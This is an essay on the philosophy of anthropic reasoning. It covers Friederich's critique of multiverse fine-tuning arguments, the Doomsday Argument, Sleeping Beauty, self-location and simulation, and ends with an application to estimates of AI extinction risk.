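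Friederich doubts there is a single best way to decide what else to set aside. He suggests two guidelines. We should be able to work out which observers we could be on each theory and how many of them there are, and we should be able to justify our prior probabilities for the theories. He calls the first task "a Gargantuan challenge".

Garriga and Vilenkin set aside only the constant, Λ. Their reference class consists of human-like observers in places where all the other constants are the same as here. They assume that regions with different values of Λ take up equal volumes within the narrow range that matters. They estimate the number of observers from the fraction of matter that gathers into objects larger than a typical galaxy. For positive values, this gives the probability density

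P(Λ) = (√π / Λ₁) × erfc[(Λ / Λ₁)^(1/3)]

Here erfc is the complementary error function, which falls from 1 towards 0 as Λ grows, and Λ₁ is about three times the value we measure. The formula implies that about 28% of these observers measure a smaller value than we do, so our value is quite ordinary.

Garriga and Vilenkin then compare the multiverse with the hypothesis that Λ just happens to have some value, with all values up to a limit from particle physics equally probable. The measurement favours the multiverse by at least 10^60 to one, but this is a weak rival. The measurement would favour the single-universe theory in Friederich's new fine-tuning argument over the multiverse, because that theory fixes Λ exactly.

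### Proxies, infinities and the freedom to choose

Some physicists have used the amount of matter in galaxies as an observer proxy, a quantity they can calculate in place of the number of observers. Others have used the growth of entropy within the region that a single observer can interact with. Friederich cites Starkman and Trotta, who found that predictions for the cosmological constant depend dramatically on the choice of proxy.

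Eternal inflation also makes it unclear what fraction of observers measure a small constant, because any universe that can form does so infinitely many times (Quanta Magazine 2014). Whole numbers raise the same problem. Half of them seem to be even, but if you list them in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, only about a third of the numbers listed at any stage are even, although every number eventually appears. Cosmologists need a rule, called a measure, for cutting off the count, but different rules give different fractions, which is known as the measure problem. Garriga and Vilenkin acknowledge that their probabilities depend on the cutoff but don't try to say which cutoff is right.

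In the book's second chapter on testing, *Testing Multiverse Theories: Approaching Practice* (2021), Friederich calls such choices "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from the social sciences. Psychologists who can analyse their data in several ways often find an effect that isn't there, without meaning to cheat. Similarly, cosmologists choose a proxy, a measure and the conditions to hold fixed, and they usually know which result they would like. Suppose there are five reasonable proxies and four reasonable measures, and each of the 20 combinations has a 5% chance of matching the observed value by luck. If the combinations were independent, the chance of at least one match would be about 64%.

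Friederich therefore thinks that the prospects for compelling evidence in favour of any specific multiverse theory "do look bad". Theories on which all universes are alike in many respects have the best chances, because it then matters less which observers we could be.

The history of the cosmological constant is partly evidence against Friederich's view. Weinberg and others published their estimates before astronomers established the constant's value in the late 1990s, so they had little opportunity to tailor the estimates to that value. Garriga and Vilenkin reconstruct a simplified version of the prediction. In the mid-1990s, physicists knew that the constant was at most about four times the density of matter. If all positive values up to that limit were equally probable, one could be 95% confident that the constant exceeded 0.2 times that density, and it did. But almost any value in the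 permitted range would have counted as a success, and Garriga and Vilenkin concede that the original papers mixed prediction with explanation.

Friederich's contents list shows that the chapter ends with a section called "A Way Out à la 'Open Science'?" A common open-science remedy in the social sciences is preregistration, in which researchers publish their method before they see the data. A cosmologist could likewise commit to a proxy and a measure before working out what they imply. This would help most with quantities that nobody has measured yet, since physicists can't forget the constants they already know. Friederich doesn't seem to regard the remedy as a cure, since he writes in the book's *Introduction* that the problem "unavoidably" creates opportunities for confirmation bias.

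Baptiste Le Bihan argues against this pessimism in *Holistic Versus Fragmented Multiverses*. In what he calls a holistic multiverse, a single underlying structure, such as the field that drives inflation, determines features of all the universes and may leave traces inside them. Physicists could look for these traces without counting observers. He also thinks we should be patient. Copernicus's theory of 1543 implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as Earth moves, but no one measured such a shift until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. Friederich's argument doesn't rule out evidence of this kind, but we couldn't infer from a trace of eternal inflation alone which constants other universes have.

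### Butterfield's defence of frameworks

The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield favours the scheme that Friederich calls incoherent. In *The Multiverse* (2026), which assesses several multiverse proposals, he ends his chapter on the cosmological one, *All the Worlds from the Primordial Bubbles*, by recommending Srednicki and Hartle's frameworks. He and Feraz Azhar had already discussed these frameworks in *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016).

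Butterfield acknowledges the difficulties. Each universe has only one value of a constant, so we are like someone estimating the average height of 10,000 people by measuring one of them. To get predictions from a multiverse theory, we have to choose a measure, describe our own situation as observers, and decide how typical we are. In his version of the scheme, a framework contains an explicit assumption about each of these, and we use Bayes' rule to test them together. He finds this clear and convincing, but admits that it is "fiendishly difficult" to apply except to toy models. Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, works with one such model, an extension of the red and blue universe.

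Butterfield calls Friederich's book "excellent", but he doesn't answer its objection to the scheme he sets out. The two approaches may be easier to combine than Friederich's criticism suggests. Once we have described our situation, we could use BIC to decide which observers should have any probability, and then use the scheme to keep track of our other assumptions. Butterfield looks forward to seeing the scheme applied to more realistic models. Friederich would presumably expect physicists to be influenced by the answer they want when they make the necessary choices. The scheme wouldn't prevent that, but it would make their choices easier for others to see.

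### Reviews of the book

Cambridge University Press quotes five reviews on its page for Friederich's 2021 book. Publishers choose such passages to sell books, so these are mostly praise. Peter Bussey, in *Contemporary Physics*, calls the book "ground-breaking" and says Friederich keeps a balanced position. He also warns that physicists may find the philosophical approach "demanding at times", the closest any of the passages comes to criticism. Phillip Helbig, in *The Observatory*, highly recommends the book and considers it well written. A. Spero only describes what it covers.

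The other two reviewers wrote for religious journals. Rodney Holder, in *Science and Christian Belief*, notes that Friederich says he has no agenda, and finds his assessment very fair. Nick Overduin, in *Calvin Theological Journal*, considers the book one of the best introductions to the topic's significance for theology, even though Friederich rejects the inference from fine-tuning to a designer. He adds that the bibliography alone is worth the price. None of the five quoted passages disputes a particular argument, about BIC or anything else.

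The page also carries endorsements, rather than reviews, from Peter Woit and Richard Dawid, with no journal named. Woit, a well-known critic of string theory, calls the book "comprehensive and even-handed". Dawid also calls it even-handed, but he is not a detached judge, since Friederich thanks him in the preface and mentions a paper they wrote together.

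## Doomsday, Adam and Eve, and Sleeping Beauty

Friederich's background information constraint excludes the Jovians from our reference class because we know we are human. He uses the same rule against the better-known Doomsday Argument, in which the other observers are future people. Brandon Carter thought of the argument but didn't publish it, and John Leslie developed it at length. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* compares two hypotheses. On Doom Early, humanity dies out within a century, and 200 billion humans will have lived in total. On Doom Late, humanity colonizes the galaxy, and the total is 200 trillion.

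About 100 billion humans have lived so far, so your birth rank (your place in the order of all human births) is roughly 100 billion. Suppose your reference class contains all humans, past, present and future. Under SSA, you then had a 1 in 200 billion chance of having exactly your rank on Doom Early, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance on Doom Late. The likelihood ratio is 1,000 to one. If ordinary evidence about wars, pandemics and asteroids had led you to give Doom Early a probability of 1%, you should now think:

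P(Early | rank) = (0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 91%

This wouldn't make precautions pointless. If better safeguards reduced the initial 1% to 0.1%, the final figure would fall from 91% to about 50%.

In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says he thinks the usual presentation has obvious flaws. The total number of humans who will ever live could be any number, not just one of two. If we start by treating all totals up to some enormous number, such as 10^100, as equally probable, learning our birth rank still makes each small total more probable relative to each large one. But there are so many more large totals that we should be over 99% confident that most humans are still to come. We also know much more than our birth rank. Someone who knows only that a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days shouldn't expect it to stop growing now. Schwarz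 doesn't think these objections remove the underlying puzzle, and he offers a cleaner version of it, discussed below.

### Adam, Eve and the deer

In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom shows that the same reasoning has stranger results. In his example, Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and they know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy. It argues that if Eve conceived, they would be the first two of billions of people, which is extremely improbable, so she almost certainly won't conceive.

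In another version, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. The chance of this is normally one in 10,000. If a child would lead to two billion people in total, Adam has a one in a billion chance of being among the first two without the deer, but is certain to be among them if it comes. The odds on the deer therefore go from about 1 to 10,000 against to about 100,000 to 1 in favour, so Adam can expect it to come without hunting. Eve can apply the same reasoning to a pack of cards that Adam has already shuffled. If they resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top, they should expect it to be there, as if Eve could change the past.

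Bostrom defends SSA against the charge that it gives Adam magical powers. Adam's resolution is a sign that the deer will come but doesn't cause it to come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. An outside observer would give the deer a chance of one in 10,000. If someone had tried this at the dawn of humanity, almost certainly no deer would have appeared. Adam would have been rational but wrong, like the ten prisoners in red cells who bet on blue. Bostrom considers it unfair to judge a rule by how well it works for the first two people who ever lived.

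This defence means SSA doesn't imply that psychokinesis exists, but Adam still gets terrible advice, which Bostrom himself finds deeply counterintuitive. He finds the same fault in the case of Quantum Joe, who is alone in the cosmos with a device that displays a random digit. Any digit except zero triggers a machine that makes 10,000 clones of him. Quantum physics gives zero a chance of 10%, yet under SSA Joe should be about 99.9% sure of it. Bostrom responds by letting the reference class vary, so that not all observers belong to the same one. Friederich also changes the reference class, but he uses a specific rule to do so.

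### Sleeping Beauty

Friederich found a similar problem in the much-discussed Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which involves a single person. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

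"Thirders" answer 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings goes with heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she was sure to wake up at some point. David Lewis, a halfer, accepted that when Beauty learns that it is Monday, her confidence in heads should rise to 2/3, since her awakening was certain to be on Monday given heads and had an even chance of being on Monday given tails. This is the Doomsday Argument with awakenings in place of people, since being early favours the hypothesis on which there are few. The researchers don't need to toss the coin before Monday night, so Beauty could be 2/3 confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads.

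In *Choosing Beauty*, Friederich (2016) presents a new version of the problem in which Lewis's answer seems to give someone bizarre causal powers. A simple example has the same effect. Suppose Beauty can choose on Sunday which side of the coin will lead to 999 extra awakenings, and the researchers toss it on Monday night. When she learns that it is Monday, Lewis's reasoning implies that she should be 99.9% confident that the coin will land on the side she didn't choose. Like Adam, she seems able to influence a chance event by arranging for many observations to follow if it goes the other way.

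Friederich proposes that no theory of self-locating belief should recommend degrees of belief as if anyone had such powers. This counts against Lewis, but it doesn't obviously prove the thirders right. A thirder who learns that it is Monday moves from 1/3 to 1/2, while double halfers say 1/2 both before and after. Once they know the day, neither group thinks that Beauty's choice has affected the toss.

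Others prefer to keep the reasoning and accept its results. Darren Bradley, who used an urn example to defend the standard multiverse argument, argues that the cases share one structure. His *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief* defends both the Doomsday Argument and the halfer answer, and traces the trouble to selection effects instead of self-location. Schwarz thinks the answer to Sleeping Beauty depends on whether rationality constrains how our beliefs change over time, and favours halfing if it does and thirding if it doesn't. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, imagines that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2, but principles that Lewis's followers accept require her to lower it once she learns that the researchers have woken her today.

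### How the constraint blocks the argument

Friederich concludes in *Puzzles of Self-Locating Belief* (2021), the ninth chapter of his book, that we can avoid all these results by choosing a reference class that fits the background evidence we used to set our probabilities. In the Doomsday Argument, the 1% probability of Doom Early came from evidence about present dangers, such as nuclear weapons. Anyone with that evidence knows roughly when they live, so they can rule out being a medieval peasant or a galactic colonist of the distant future. Under BIC, the reference class therefore contains at most the people alive now, and their number is the same on both hypotheses. Your birth rank is then equally probable on Doom Early and Doom Late, so your confidence in Doom Early stays at 1%.

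You could also set aside your knowledge of the date. Under BIC, the reference class then includes future people, and the factor of 1,000 is correct. But you can no longer start from 1%, because you used your knowledge of the date to work out that figure. The Doomsday Argument combines a prior based on one body of information with a reference class based on another.

The same goes for Adam. He gives the deer one chance in 10,000 based on what he knows about his surroundings, including that he is one of the first two people. He couldn't be one of his own descendants, so their number doesn't affect the odds. Beauty likewise couldn't be in any of the later awakenings once she knows that it is Monday.

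BIC also deals with a version of the Doomsday Argument that survives other attempts to weaken it. The physicist Richard Gott starts with a prior for the total number of humans, N, that is proportional to 1/N. He treats every birth rank as equally likely given N, and infers with 95% confidence that N is less than 20 times our rank, which would mean fewer than two trillion humans. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, shows that denying our typicality doesn't help, because assuming that we probably came very early in human history still gives a definite, though different, prediction. His solution is to represent ignorance by a family of probability distributions. BIC is more drastic, because someone who already knows their rank doesn't assign probabilities to ranks. This leaves only Gott's prior, restricted to totals above our rank. Its probabilities add up to infinity,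 so no prediction follows.

### Can we set aside the date?

Friederich's answer about the Jovians also applies to the date. It is hard to say how probable early extinction should seem to someone who doesn't know whether humanity has invented nuclear weapons, or even farming.

Schwarz's version of the puzzle makes this answer harder to defend. A device will destroy humanity if some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and secure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. You don't need to know anything about human history to think that even and odd are equally likely. Suppose the totals are again 200 billion and 200 trillion. If you start with equal odds and don't know when you live, learning your birth rank should make you 99.9% confident that the digit is even.

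If you instead use everything you know, BIC lets you keep the probability at one half, which seems right. As with the Jovians, the two calculations agree only if you start with SIA's prior, which here favours the odd digit by 1,000 to 1 merely because an odd digit would lead to more people. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the Doomsday Argument and some even stranger conclusions.

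In some cases, people really don't know their position. The primer describes a hundred numbered cubicles. If a coin lands heads, every cubicle gets a person; if it lands tails, only the first ten do. You wake up in one, think heads and tails equally likely, and then find that your number is 7. You should now be about 91% confident of tails. BIC permits this inference because, before you saw the number, you could have been anyone in the cubicles. So Friederich hasn't shown that a low rank is never evidence for a small population.

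To some extent, BIC moves the problem into the choice of background information. I think the move is still worth making, because we are not in the position of the people in the cubicles. Nobody estimates the risk of extinction before finding out which century it is. The Doomsday Argument needs a prior that nobody has, and Friederich is right that we can't substitute one we formed in a different way.

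### Self-indication and Adlam's scepticism

SIA supplies the missing prior by multiplying the odds of Doom Late by 1,000. Your birth rank then cancels this factor, which returns you to 1%. *The Noonday Argument* (2021), which uses Sleeping Beauty as a model of the Doomsday Argument, describes a choice between starting with a bias against short histories, if you use SIA, and ending with a bias against long ones, if you don't. BIC gives the same 1% without either bias, provided that you reason only from your actual state of knowledge. SIA also has the drawback of committing you to the presumptuous philosopher's certainty about the size of the cosmos.

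In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam (2024) rejects the question that SSA and SIA try to answer. She distinguishes two kinds of self-locating uncertainty, superficial and pure. If you wake up and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is superficial, because a physical process determined when you woke and you can reason about that process. Your uncertainty is pure if the possible world is fixed and contains several observers with exactly the same experiences, and you wonder which of them you are. No process made you one of these observers rather than another, so you have no process to reason about. She argues that rationality then requires only that your probabilities be consistent.

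Adlam, in *Questioning Self-Location*, illustrates this with seven duplicates of one person, each with a different hair colour, who wake up and bet on their own colour before looking in a mirror. If they want to maximize their total winnings, each should bet as if all seven colours were equally likely. But if they know that the red-haired duplicate will die too soon to enjoy any money, they may want to benefit only the other six, in which case each should bet as if red were impossible. Adlam concludes that, from a practical point of view, these probabilities only reflect whom one cares about. Bostrom's betting argument for the prisoners has this weakness because it assumes that each prisoner wants to maximize everyone's winnings.

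Adlam also thinks that purely self-locating information should never change our beliefs about the world as a whole. If birth rank is information of this kind, we can't use it to infer how long humanity will last. But the Doomsday Argument fits her definition poorly, because people in other centuries don't have our experiences and we are not wondering whether we are one of them. She assumes without argument that the uncertainty in her scientific examples is purely self-locating. Her case is stronger where the other observers might be indistinguishable from us.

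### Simulated observers

The simulation argument is such a case. Suppose we have reason to think that, of every 1,000 observers with experiences exactly like yours, 999 are computer simulations. If you must consider yourself equally likely to be any of them, you should be 99.9% confident that you are simulated. Adlam denies that you must consider them equally likely. You could consistently give more weight to the observers who aren't simulated, and no one could show from the numbers alone that you were mistaken.

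BIC helps less here than it did with future people. If nothing you know rules out that you are a simulation, the rule puts simulated observers in your reference class, and Friederich recommends treating yourself as equally likely to be any member of that class when your information is neutral between them. Someone who accepts BIC could still question our reasons for expecting many simulations. Those reasons come from the computers and physics we see around us, which may be poor evidence about the world in which the simulation runs if we are simulated. Friederich raises a similar doubt about which scientific results a possible Jovian could rely on, but the application to simulations is not his.

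### Extinction and AI

Some writers have used typicality to reach conclusions about AI. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, extends SSA with a principle of his own and infers that superintelligent AI is less likely to arise than we would otherwise think. The forum post *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument?* considers the AI's point of view. If the number of AI systems keeps growing exponentially, an AI that reasons this way today will find itself surprisingly early among AIs.

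Such arguments depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Imagine that AI wipes out humanity after 200 billion humans have lived, and that 200 trillion AI minds follow. If only humans count, our birth rank favours this catastrophe by 1,000 to 1 over a future with 200 trillion humans. If AI minds count as well, that advantage disappears, and compared with either of these futures, our early position favours an extinction that leaves no minds behind. The primer raises a related doubt about whether our technologically advanced descendants would belong in our class. Under BIC, we don't need to decide which minds count, because any estimate that relies on what we know about AI today also relies on our knowing that we are humans living now. Neither future people nor future AIs therefore enter the calculation. Friederich's conclusion concerns the Doomsday Argument, but it extends to these cases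 without new assumptions.

The Fermi paradox raises a different issue about typicality, this time among civilizations. There are a great many planets, yet we see no sign of other civilizations. Friederich discusses the paradox in his chapter on the standard multiverse argument, after a section titled "The Lucky Civilization". Another forum post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, appeals to it in a discussion of AI risk. If there are others like us, it would be odd for us alone to have passed the "Great Filter", whatever stops civilizations from becoming visible across space. We do observe this silence, and a theory on which AIs often spread across galaxies has to account for it. We can weigh this evidence without treating our civilization as if it had been drawn at random.

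Arguments from past survival don't depend on a reference class in the same way. According to the forum post *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, our record of survival makes us underestimate the danger, since nobody would be around to observe a record that included extinction. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this "shadow" over our past is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and Thomas thinks it doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence.

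Counting our survival as evidence makes only a modest difference if we have faced the risk for a short time. Suppose the annual risk of extinction from some technology is either 1% or 0.01%. The chance of surviving 80 years is about 45% in the first case and 99% in the second, so survival favours the lower risk by only about 2.2 to 1. BIC doesn't settle whether to count survival as evidence, but it implies that if we formed our estimate of the risk knowing that we had survived, we shouldn't adjust it for our survival again.

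Most evidence about AI risk concerns how AI systems behave in tests, how they respond to training and how well people can monitor them, and it doesn't depend on counting observers. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause our extinction, and researchers then observe behaviour that is three times as probable if the danger is real as it is otherwise. Your confidence should rise to about 14%. Under the Doomsday Argument, with the same two totals and AI as the only threat, you would have been 98% confident before the discovery and 99% after it, so the research would barely have changed your view. If Friederich is right, your birth rank gives you no further reason to expect extinction, and your confidence should still rise from 5% to 14%.
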